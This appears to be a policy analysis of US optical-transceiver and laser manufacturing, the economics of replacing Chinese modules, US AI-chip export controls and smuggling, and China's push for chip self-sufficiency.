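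The argument about skill is that engineers learn to raise yields by running production lines, and a country without the lines eventually loses engineers who can do this. According to NVIDIA's *Coherent Breaks Ground on Expanded Texas Facility, Scaling AI’s Optical Backbone*, Bell Labs demonstrated a room-temperature semiconductor laser in 1970, before most of the manufacturing moved overseas. An American company with a factory in Malaysia keeps some of this knowledge, but the local workforce gets most of the daily experience.

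### Most of the new money is going into lasers

NVIDIA (2026) announced on 2 March that it would invest $2 billion in Coherent and buy billions of dollars' worth of its lasers and networking products. The same day, it announced that it would also invest $2 billion in Lumentum and buy billions of dollars' worth of its laser components (NVIDIA, 2026). Both deals give Nvidia rights to future capacity, but neither is exclusive.

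Coherent is expanding its laser factory in Sherman, Texas, which Texas Instruments built to make silicon chips. The project will cost $650 million, according to Construction Digital's *Coherent & NVIDIA's US$650m Texas Facility Breaks Ground*. Coherent says in a statement carried by I-Connect007 that the expansion will double the site's production space and quadruple its wafer capacity. Sherman uses 6-inch indium phosphide wafers, which each yield far more lasers than the 3-inch and 4-inch wafers that most of the world's indium phosphide factories still use.

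Lumentum is converting a working chip factory in Greensboro, North Carolina, and expects production to ramp up in mid-2028. It bought the site from the chipmaker Qorvo for a reported $18 million, according to *Lumentum to fabricate InP lasers at major new US fab* (2026). The purchase included an experienced workforce, yet Lumentum still needs about two years to reach volume production. A company building a new factory would presumably need longer.

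Applied Optoelectronics is the main company building module factories in the United States. In February, it announced that it might spend up to $300 million on a new factory and its headquarters in Sugar Land, near Houston (Applied Optoelectronics, 2026). It has since started work on two more buildings in nearby Pearland, which total almost 400,000 square feet.

| Site | Product | Investment | Direct jobs | Timing |
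|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent, Sherman | Indium phosphide lasers | $650 million | Over 550 | Construction began in June 2026 |
| Lumentum, Greensboro | Indium phosphide lasers | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Over 400 | Ramp-up in mid-2028 |
| Applied Optoelectronics, Sugar Land | 800G and 1.6T modules | Over $279 million | 500 | First production planned for late in the third quarter of 2026 |
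| Applied Optoelectronics, Pearland | 800G and 1.6T modules | – | – | Opening planned for early 2027 |

The Sugar Land investment and job figures come from the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Semiconductor Innovation Fund Grant To AOI* (2026). The state is contributing $20.9 million, or about $42,000 per job. Together, the first three projects in the table would support about 1,450 direct jobs for more than $1 billion of investment, and Lumentum's figure includes existing jobs that the company will keep. This makes employment a weak reason to bring the industry to the United States.

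In May, the American fibre maker Corning announced a partnership with Nvidia to increase US production of optical connectivity products, according to a notice in I-Connect007. Corning does not compete with Innolight in modules, but more American fibre and connectors could reduce the need for Chinese passive parts.

Nvidia's investments do little for assembly and testing, which Cignal AI considers the hardest stage to expand. They still make commercial sense, because lasers earn higher margins and Nvidia needs them for both plug-in modules and its co-packaged switches. But if laser output grows and assembly outside China does not, many of the extra American lasers will end up in Chinese modules.

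### Can assembly catch up?

Applied Optoelectronics (2026) told investors in August that it could make almost 200,000 fast modules (800G and 1.6T) a month. It plans to reach 650,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 930,000 by the end of 2027, when more than half would come from Texas.

Actual output has been much lower than this capacity. The company's 800G revenue was $12.8 million in the second quarter of 2026, when it had not yet started shipping 1.6T modules. At $400 each, close to the average price implied by Cignal AI's industry totals, that comes to 32,000 modules, about a tenth of what the factories could have made by the company's own figures. Management said capacity and scarce components were holding back sales, but given this gap, components and customer approval probably mattered more than floor space.

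The low output helps explain why an equipment vendor told Fierce Network in August that nobody was building transceivers in the United States "at any volume". Output has grown since then. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Optoelectronics (AAOI) Returns to GAAP Profit on AI Transceiver Surge* (2026) reports third-quarter data-centre revenue of $155.6 million, up from $43.9 million a year earlier.

The company's record suggests that its targets are only somewhat optimistic. It planned to make 100,000 800G modules a month by the end of 2025 and twice as many by mid-2026, according to Quartr's *Applied Optoelectronics (AAOI) Investor presentation summary*. It came close to both targets a few months late. Its latest forecast implies revenue of just over $1 billion for 2026, slightly below the $1.1 billion it predicted in August.

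Even if Applied Optoelectronics meets every target, it can replace only part of what the United States buys from Chinese companies. TrendForce's *AI Interconnect Boom Drives Southeast Asia Outsourcing Expansion* (2026) forecasts worldwide shipments of more than 92 million transceivers in 2026. TrendForce also estimates that Chinese exporters to North America have 46% of world capacity, which would be about 42 million modules a year if all factories used the same share of their capacity. Applied Optoelectronics plans to add capacity for about 8.8 million a year between August 2026 and the end of 2027, roughly a fifth of the Chinese exporters' output, and demand will also have grown by then.

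Other companies would therefore have to supply most of the replacement modules, and they are mainly expanding in Asia. TrendForce reports that Coherent and Lumentum used to rely mostly on their own factories but now outsource more of their production. They prefer partners already operating in Southeast Asia, so Taiwanese manufacturers there have received orders. TrendForce's *Optical Interconnect Supply Chain Restructuring and Opportunities* says that suppliers to the North American market must now have capacity outside China.

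A ban on Chinese optical modules may not benefit Taiwanese companies in every part of the business. Industry sources cited in *US curbs on Chinese optical modules cloud Taiwan suppliers* (Han, 2026) expect Coherent and Lumentum to gain most. Both make their own continuous-wave lasers, so a Taiwanese laser maker that now sells to Chinese assemblers could lose those customers without winning new ones.

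Cignal AI says a ban could benefit three contract manufacturers, Fabrinet, Sanmina and Jabil, but that they would first have to invest heavily in capacity. Fabrinet cannot meet its present orders because of parts shortages. If a ban caused Innolight's factories in Thailand to lose their American customers, Fabrinet could benefit by hiring some of the factories' trained workers.

### How long would it take?

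The two vendors who spoke to Fierce Network estimate that a company in a hurry would need two to three years to set up an American module factory. They think moving the whole network of suppliers would take perhaps five to ten years.

The two-to-three-year estimate looks long for an experienced company. Applied Optoelectronics broke ground in Sugar Land in February 2026 and planned to start production there before October. But it was building a few hundred yards from its headquarters, already had customers, and designs much of its own machinery. Two to three years is plausible for a newcomer, which would also have to develop a process and wait for customers to approve it.

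The longer estimate reflects how many outside suppliers a module factory needs. One vendor explained that supply chains are organised around production in Malaysia or China, so a manufacturer building modules in America would have to either persuade its suppliers to move or have their parts shipped in. Shipping is possible because most parts are small and light, but it makes production problems slower to fix. The vendor's point is also a good argument for expanding in Malaysia, where many of the suppliers already are.

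Another obstacle is that much of the skilled labour in optics production is in Southeast Asia, and the vendors say American factories would need a huge training programme. Applied Optoelectronics says its automated lines need 85% fewer labour hours and would work almost anywhere. If so, high American wages matter less than the vendors fear. But the company is promoting its own technology, and its Chinese competitors can automate too.

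A US rule meant to reduce dependence on China could hold back the factories in allied countries that are best able to replace Chinese supply. If officials listed all foreign-made transceivers, as they did with routers, Fabrinet would need an exemption to sell new models made in Thailand. To get one, it would have to commit to moving production to the United States.

### Is price or capacity the tighter limit?

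Manufacturers expect a 25% premium for American-made equipment, well above the 5% to 7% that customers expect to pay, but that premium would cost an owner less than a long delay.

The earlier cluster of 100,000 accelerators has $4 billion of servers and 350,000 modules at $1,000 each. If the servers are useful for five years, each day the whole cluster is idle wastes about $2.2 million of their value. For each premium, the table gives the length of delay that would cost the owner the same amount.

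| Premium on modules | Extra cost | Share of server and module budget | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $17.5 million | 0.4% | 8 days |
| 7% | $24.5 million | 0.6% | 11 days |
| 25% | $87.5 million | 2% | 40 days |
| 100% | $350 million | 8% | 160 days |

An owner would do better to pay 25% more for modules than to wait two months for cheaper ones. Counterpoint Research expects a ban to delay clusters by several quarters, so even paying double would be better than waiting. The budget leaves out buildings, power equipment and switches, and including them would make the premium an even smaller share of the total.

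The extra cost would also be small for the country as a whole. TrendForce expects the world market for AI transceivers to reach $26 billion in 2026. If American companies bought all of them and paid 25% more, they would spend an extra $6.5 billion, about 1% of the $670 billion that the largest data-centre operators may spend this year. During a shortage, production capacity is a tighter limit than cost.

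Price will matter more once the shortage ends, because the new factories' survival will depend on it. Suppose a Chinese module sells for $1,000 and an American company must charge $1,250 to earn a gross margin of 30%, about what Applied Optoelectronics earned in the second quarter. Each module then costs the American company $875 to make. If customers will pay only 7% more than the Chinese price, it must sell at $1,070, and its gross margin falls to 18%.

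It would have to pay for research, sales staff and interest out of that margin. Applied Optoelectronics had a small operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 even though demand exceeded supply, partly because it is spending heavily to grow. At a margin of 18%, the loss would have been much larger. Investors know this, which is one reason few will fund an American assembly plant based only on today's shortage.

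### Tariffs, subsidies, contracts and buying rules

Tariffs have done little to encourage American production. The administration exempted transceivers from the tariffs it introduced in 2025, so imported modules kept their price advantage. A tariff would have to cover imports from Thailand and Malaysia as well as China to close a 25% gap, and that would penalise the allied factories that the United States needs in the meantime.

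Tariffs also raise costs for American factories that import parts. Applied Optoelectronics paid $1.9 million in direct tariffs in the second quarter of 2026, about 1% of its revenue. It later received a $5.7 million refund because the emergency tariffs had been overturned, but a company that had built a factory relying on those tariffs would have lost their protection. Both vendors told Fierce Network that they wanted incentives rather than tariffs.

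Subsidies have been small compared with private investment. NIST's *The Department of Commerce’s CHIPS Program Announces a Letter of Intent* (2026) describes up to $50 million for Coherent's Sherman factory under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. This is less than 8% of the project's cost and a fortieth of Nvidia's investment in the company. The letter of intent is not yet a final award, although Nvidia calls it a grant. Texas paid a similar share of an earlier project at the site, $14.1 million towards a $154 million investment, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Semiconductor Innovation Fund Grant To Coherent* (2026).

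A construction grant suits a laser factory better than a module assembly plant. A laser factory needs expensive equipment but can charge high prices once it is running, whereas an American assembly plant faces higher costs on every module it makes. Applied Optoelectronics plans to make about 5.6 million modules a year in Texas. At $400 each, a 25% premium on that output would be $560 million a year, while the state is contributing a single payment of $20.9 million.

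A purchase commitment directly addresses this problem by assuring a factory of orders after the shortage ends. Nvidia has such deals with Coherent and Lumentum, and *AOI Announces Multi-Year Long-Term Agreement with Tier-1 Hyperscale Datacenter Customer* (2026) reports a November contract between Applied Optoelectronics and a large cloud company. These buyers want reliable supply but may not care which country it comes from. Coherent, for example, could meet much of its commitment to Nvidia with modules assembled in Asia.

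A government can create demand for domestic products by attaching conditions to its funding. The $42.5 billion federal Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme, for example, requires the companies it funds to buy certain network equipment made in the United States. One vendor considers the programme a success because the Commerce Department first asked manufacturers what they could realistically make, and because the manufacturers knew that customers would pay the higher price.

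That model is hard to copy for AI data centres, because private companies pay for most of them. The government could apply a similar rule to its own data centres or those built on federal land, but this would cover only a small part of the market. It could also pay manufacturers the difference between the 25% premium they need and the 7% that customers will accept. For the planned Texas output, this would cost about $400 million a year if modules are priced at $400 each, or $1 billion at $1,000, the price of a 1.6T module.

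These tools would work best together. An industry analyst told Fierce Network that any ban should come with subsidies, and pointed to the CHIPS Act's support for the U.S. factories of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. For transceivers, long-term contracts deserve priority over construction grants, because contracts would still protect a factory if Washington dropped the ban.

### What would co-packaged optics change?

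Moving the optics into the switch would reduce the number of modules the United States has to replace. Each accelerator would need one plug-in module instead of three and a half, so Applied Optoelectronics' planned Texas output could connect 5.6 million new accelerators a year instead of 1.6 million.

It would also change who does the most valuable work. TrendForce expects competition to shift from assembling modules to making optical chips on wafers and packaging them with other chips. Taiwan is strong in both, as well as in testing and server assembly. American companies could also gain. GlobalFoundries, a US chipmaker, introduced an optical module for co-packaged designs in May 2026.

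More production in Taiwan would increase exposure to a war there. The added risk is smaller than it looks, because Taiwan also makes most of the advanced AI chips. A war that stopped shipments of optical engines would also stop shipments of the accelerators they connect, so a reserve supply of optics would have few new chips to connect.

China would keep some of the work. The lasers for a co-packaged switch usually sit in a module on the front panel, where technicians can replace them. Coherent supplies these modules for Nvidia's switches, and Applied Optoelectronics plans to make about 400,000 a month in 2028. But Cignal AI notes that companies also assemble some of the modules in China, and a broad ban might cover those. Chinese makers of passive parts are also well placed to supply the many fibre connections in these switches.

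The change will probably not come on a large scale until about 2030, too late to solve the present problem, but the prospect of it may discourage companies from building the assembly plants that would. A plant for plug-in modules that opens in 2028 could lose much of its market within a few years, whereas a laser factory can supply both designs. This difference is consistent with Nvidia's investments and gives private investors another reason to leave module assembly to the companies that already dominate it.

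## How do US chip export controls shape the compute race?

US export controls have helped keep China's output of AI chips to a small percentage of America's. They have done less to limit the computing power Chinese companies can use, because those companies have bought American chips legally, smuggled them and rented them in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop them from renting the chips abroad.

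### How the controls grew

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022, covering the most powerful AI accelerators, supercomputers and the tools that make advanced chips. An accelerator was controlled only if it had both high processing power and very fast links to other chips, so Nvidia made versions with slower links to sell in China. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) made high processing power enough on its own for an accelerator to be controlled.

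The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking tools. It relies on a legal provision that lets US controls cover goods foreign companies make abroad with American technology, software or machinery. Most advanced chip factories use American tools, so Washington can restrict Chinese purchases of memory from South Korea and accelerators from Taiwan.

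In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many accelerators most countries could buy. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally repeal it for another 18 months.

### Which chips can China buy?

The US government does not let China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but it considers sales of the H200, a powerful chip from the older Hopper generation. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials judge H200 applications case by case and presume they will refuse applications for faster chips.

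The rule published in the Federal Register sets strict conditions. Exporters must show that sales to China will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need. Total shipments of a chip to China cannot exceed half of those to US customers, so the limit should stop growing once American buyers move to newer chips. Chinese buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory must test each shipment in the United States. Because the chips pass through the United States, the government can also collect a 25% tariff on them.

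Beijing then became the bigger obstacle. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Kessler pressed staff to approve sales faster. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. Each buyer's American licence apparently covers up to 100,000 chips, but most of them must stay outside the mainland.

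Washington has approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the three months to 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia also left such sales out of its forecast for the next quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

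About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. That count is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales, which would work out to $4,000 per chip, far too little for an accelerator of this class. Earlier sales cannot easily explain the difference, because few H200s had arrived by July. Either Nvidia has not yet booked most of the sales or the count is too high.

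### Memory and tools

HBM is harder for China to replace than processors, because South Korean and American companies make almost all of it. The December 2024 package requires a licence to sell HBM to China. It also allows limited exports of equipment to less advanced chip factories under strict conditions, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

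The controls on chipmaking tools are tightest for extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, told the Senate in June that American coordination with the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines, had helped keep China from the frontier since 2019 (Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*). The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says the equipment controls have left SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, stuck at the 7-nanometre generation.

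China can still buy many other chipmaking tools. According to Feith, American firms exploit loopholes by shipping from factories abroad, and Japanese and Dutch suppliers sell China equipment, parts and servicing. If the United States restricts a tool but its allies do not, China still gets it and an American company loses the sale.

Members of Congress want to force a decision on these tools. A bill published by the US House of Representatives (2026) lists certain machines and factories. If officials decided that any of these was not a chokepoint, they would have to explain why and certify that the government had no information to the contrary.

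Controls on named companies have a similar weakness. In November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended a rule that would have extended a listed company's restrictions to any firm it owned at least half of. While the trade truce keeps that rule suspended, a restricted Chinese company can still buy through an unlisted subsidiary.

| Item | Access for Chinese companies in late 2026 |
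|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell accelerators | BIS presumes refusal |
| Nvidia H200 accelerators | Case by case, with a 25% tariff; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| High-bandwidth memory | Needs a licence |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | Blocked, with Dutch cooperation |
| Other advanced chipmaking tools | Restricted, with large gaps |
| Accelerators rented abroad | Data centre needs a licence above a threshold |

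### What the remote-access rule does

Export controls traditionally apply when a physical item crosses a border. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import Blackwell chips could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia.

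Some Chinese companies apparently bought chips abroad as well. Feith says that when the administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, it also appeared to drop an older restriction on Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries, allowing them to buy servers with Blackwell chips. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance that the older restriction still applied. This clarified the rule for later sales but left doubt about sales made in the previous year.

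*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), deals with rented chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that accelerators will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will consider applications case by case.

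The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs almost 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is just under 16,000. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equated 790 million TPP with about 50,000 high-end accelerators, which is nearly the same TPP per chip. The threshold therefore equals the TPP of about 760 H200s, or of fewer Blackwells.

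Suppose a Malaysian company owns 5,000 H200s and rents 2,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer:

- If it wants more accelerators for the same service, its supplier needs a licence.
- If the service began before the rule, the data centre must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face future export restrictions.
- If it bought the chips for Malaysian customers and later switched them to the Chinese developer, the change of use needs a licence.
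- If the customer is a Chinese online shop that uses the chips only to recommend products, the remote-access control does not apply.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems because it does not think they pose the same threat. The exemption could be hard to police, because a company can switch the same accelerators from recommending videos to training a language model within a day.

The rule separately requires a licence for accelerators going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. BIS also threatens penalties, such as import restrictions and tighter export controls, against countries that tolerate evasion.

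The rule also makes it harder for some foreign chip designers to order accelerators from factories such as TSMC's. BIS presumes that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip, and the designer now has fewer ways to prove otherwise. Feith had warned in June that Chinese companies might be able to order advanced chips from TSMC or Samsung.

The rule should restrict training more than everyday use of AI models. A Chinese company could rent 700 H200s from each of several unrelated data centres and stay below the threshold at every one. It could use them to answer customers' questions, because each site can work alone. But to train one large model, it would have to connect the sites, and BIS adds together the computing power of data centres that share work over a network.

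The rule does not appear to cover data centres inside the United States. It applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so an American supplier that sells chips to a data centre in Virginia is not exporting them. Feith named Virginia as one of the places where Chinese companies can rent accelerators.

In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar called the rule an "important step". The law firm Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "contestable" claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deals. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so it could still change the threshold.

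### Smuggling and enforcement

Some buyers evade these licences through smuggling. Epoch AI, cited by Feith, estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the processing power of one Nvidia H100, so the number of physical chips may differ. The median estimate, about 660,000, is roughly a third of China's total computing power.

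US prosecutors alleged in a March 2026 indictment that smugglers sent $2.5 billion of servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. Feith says it would be the largest export-control case in American history. At about $40,000 per accelerator, the servers would contain roughly 60,000, less than a tenth of the median smuggling estimate. The Department of Justice (2026) says prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. If the median estimate is about right, those cases probably cover only a small part of the smuggling.

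The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened the investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean officials. The Justice Department then took the lead.

The official timeline does not mention Nvidia's lawyer, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report that the Commerce investigation stalled after the lawyer intervened. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request, and no charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed had been reported by 11 November. Both accounts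 may be true, since an agency often steps back when prosecutors open a criminal case.

The Megaspeed affair has exposed divisions in the administration, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually writes export rules itself, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the remote access rule.

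Investigators find it hard to trace a chip after several companies have resold it. The proposed Chip Security Act would require manufacturers to add technical measures that detect and prevent diversion. Feith also wants BIS to blacklist more companies, and says additions to its main blacklist, the Entity List, are on track for their lowest annual total in a decade.

### How large is the compute gap?

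The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that US companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, while Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, or 0.9% to 2.3% of the US total. The US total covers chips that American companies design, including the many that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

Estimates like this multiply the number of chips of each type by their performance relative to a B300. Feith says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. At that ratio, the think tank's range implies that Huawei will make between about 300,000 and 1.3 million accelerators.

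The Council on Foreign Relations assumed much higher production of 2 million Huawei chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's output would fall as a share of Nvidia's, because Nvidia's chips are improving quickly and its sales are growing. A later Epoch AI estimate covers memory supply separately.

| Source | Huawei's 2026 output | Compared with | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
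| Institute for Progress, in Feith | 0.9% to 2.3% | All US AI chips | About 300,000 to 1.3 million Huawei chips (inferred) |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 4%, falling to 2% in 2027 | Nvidia | Very high Huawei production |
| Epoch AI | Under 4% | Nvidia | Includes stockpiled and smuggled memory |
| Epoch AI | About 1% | Nvidia | Chinese-made memory only |

The gap is very large by all of these estimates. The think tank and the Council both argue for strict controls, but Epoch AI reaches a similar result by a different method. It expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until 2030, even as Chinese memory production grows.

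SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about die production, estimating that SMIC could make tens of millions of Huawei processor dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. A die is the bare piece of silicon before a factory packages it with memory, and Huawei's main accelerator needs two. Even 20 million dies would make only 10 million accelerators. If each had a fifth of a B300's computing power, together they would equal 2 million B300s, less than a third of US output. Building that many accelerators would also take far more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than Huawei can get.

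China's computing power depends on the chips it can get from abroad as well as those it makes. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, Adamson, Khan and colleagues compared how much computing power each country would obtain in 2026 under different export policies. If the United States sold China no AI chips and stopped all smuggling, it would obtain 31 times as much computing power as China. If it approved exports of the B30A, a smaller Blackwell chip intended for China, it would obtain less than four times as much. In their most extreme scenario, in which other American companies also sold China comparable chips, China would obtain slightly more than the United States.

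The H200s stored in Hong Kong show how much imports matter. Feith says Huawei's latest chip is weaker than the H100, and the H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more memory. If Reuters' count of 600,000 stored H200s is right, they have at least as much processing power as 600,000 of Huawei's latest chips, which could be a large part of the company's output for the year.

### Do the controls help or backfire?

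Supporters say the controls give the United States extra time. Feith points out that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called a shortage of advanced chips a major constraint. These statements are good evidence that the controls hinder Chinese AI companies, though they do not show that the United States has used the extra time well.

More computing power has not given the United States an equally large lead in AI models. The Rhodium Group study scores China slightly higher for models, though that score is partly based on market share. The result suggests that a country with far fewer chips can still compete.

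Supporters also want to keep the chips from China's armed forces. Feith cites a Reuters report that two Chinese universities with military links bought Super Micro servers. But many military tasks, such as recognising vehicles in drone footage, need little computing power, and smugglers can supply small numbers of chips. Controls are better suited to slowing the training of the largest models, which BIS fears could help with cyberattacks and weapons design.

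Critics such as Paul Triolo argue that the controls have spread too widely and encourage Chinese companies to replace American products. A Chinese cloud company that cannot buy from Nvidia buys from a domestic supplier, which can spend the revenue on developing a better chip. The cloud company's engineers also write software for the domestic supplier's chips, so they may not switch back. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", though Nvidia had billions of dollars of sales at stake.

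Feith replies that China would pursue self-sufficiency in chips anyway, because it came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. These examples show that China can replace foreign products without the pressure of controls, but controls could still speed this up, because a company has a stronger reason to use a poor domestic chip when it cannot buy a good foreign one.

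When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, Beijing restricted imports even though the chip was much better than any Huawei could make in large numbers. Lifting the controls now would therefore be unlikely to end China's drive for self-sufficiency. But Beijing may be cautious partly because Washington has cut off supplies before. Washington blocked the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, in April 2025 and allowed it again in July.

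On balance, the case for restricting HBM and the most advanced chipmaking tools is strong, because China cannot yet replace them and their supply limits how many good chips it can make. The case is weaker for controls that allied suppliers can undercut. The new licence requirement for Thailand and Malaysia also has a diplomatic drawback, because the United States wants factories in those countries to make optical modules that replace Chinese ones.

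### Could Washington restrict the parts in Chinese transceivers?

The US government could probably stop Innolight and Eoptolink from buying the digital signal processors (DSPs) they need for their fastest modules, because the main suppliers, Broadcom and Marvell, are American. Current controls focus on accelerators, memory and chipmaking tools, so BIS would have to add high-speed DSPs to its control list or put the module makers on the Entity List. The Pentagon's 1260H list, which already includes Innolight, does not restrict exports.

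BIS could also act without publishing a rule. It can privately notify a company by letter that sales to a particular customer need a licence, and it has reportedly done this for sales to a Chinese chip factory. Shipping DSPs to Innolight's factories in Thailand would not get round a restriction on Innolight, because BIS can also cover its foreign subsidiaries.

Lasers would be harder to control. If the US acted alone, Innolight could try to buy more from Japanese suppliers. The US could claim authority over Japanese lasers that depend on American technology, but a restriction would be easier to enforce with Japan's help.

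A DSP ban would do the most business damage to Chinese module makers, but the resulting module shortage would hit American data centres hardest. Chinese makers export most of their fastest modules, and cutting off Innolight and Eoptolink could remove more than half of the world's supply of these modules once the two companies used up their DSP stocks. An import ban on new models would still let American buyers order old ones, whereas a DSP ban would stop production of both.

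Broadcom and Marvell would lose their largest group of module customers. They could sell more DSPs to Coherent and Fabrinet, but only as fast as those companies added assembly lines. American laser makers, which are already short of capacity, would lose less unless Beijing retaliated by delaying indium phosphide licences.

Washington could instead restrict only DSPs for modules bound for Chinese data centres. That would protect American supply and make it harder for China to build large clusters. BIS would have to rely on Innolight to keep the two sets of modules apart, or on inspections of its factories. The restriction would also give Chinese chip designers a protected market for their own DSPs.

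A broad DSP ban therefore makes more sense as a threat than as a first move. Imposing one while the United States still receives Chinese modules would cause the shortage Washington fears. The United States would have much less to lose by withholding DSPs if Beijing had already stopped selling the modules. The threat will weaken as Chinese designers improve, but for now it gives Beijing another reason to keep supplying them.

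## How is China reducing its own dependence?

China is discouraging purchases of American AI chips while Huawei and other companies try to replace them. Huawei's chips are much weaker than Nvidia's best, so Huawei connects far more of them using optical links, which Chinese companies are good at making. This gets more work out of each chip, but China still has too few chips.

### Beijing's case against American chips

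On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a weaker chip made for China. The regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, Fortune (2025) reported.

The regulator relied on American statements. US lawmakers had called for exported chips to have "tracking and positioning" functions, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates a further claim, that American experts had revealed Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature. None of this shows that Chinese engineers had found a backdoor in an H20.

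Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". The regulator does not appear to have published any finding against the H20 since then.

The allegation is unproven, but a hidden function would be easier to build into an accelerator than into a transceiver, because an accelerator works on unencrypted data and runs complex software from its maker. An operator could block a shutdown command by isolating the chip from outside networks, but that would not help if the chip were designed to stop working without regular permission to continue.

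American policy has also strengthened Beijing's argument for reducing China's dependence. A Chinese buyer could reasonably ask what the anti-smuggling measures in the proposed Chip Security Act might do besides prevent smuggling.

| | Washington on Chinese modules | Beijing on Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|
| Feared function | Firmware that disables a link | Tracking and remote shutdown |
| Main argument | Chinese law can compel companies to help the state | US lawmakers want tracking in exported chips |
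| Publicly documented malicious product | None | None |
| Policy in late 2026 | Draft ban on new models | Few H200 imports approved, and a draft plan for mostly Chinese technology in a national network |

### Limits in state-backed data centres

Beijing can also keep foreign chips out through its own spending. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes a draft five-year plan for a national network of AI data centres that would use 80% Chinese technology. China would spend about $59 billion a year under the plan, less than a tenth of what the world's largest data-centre operators may spend in 2026.

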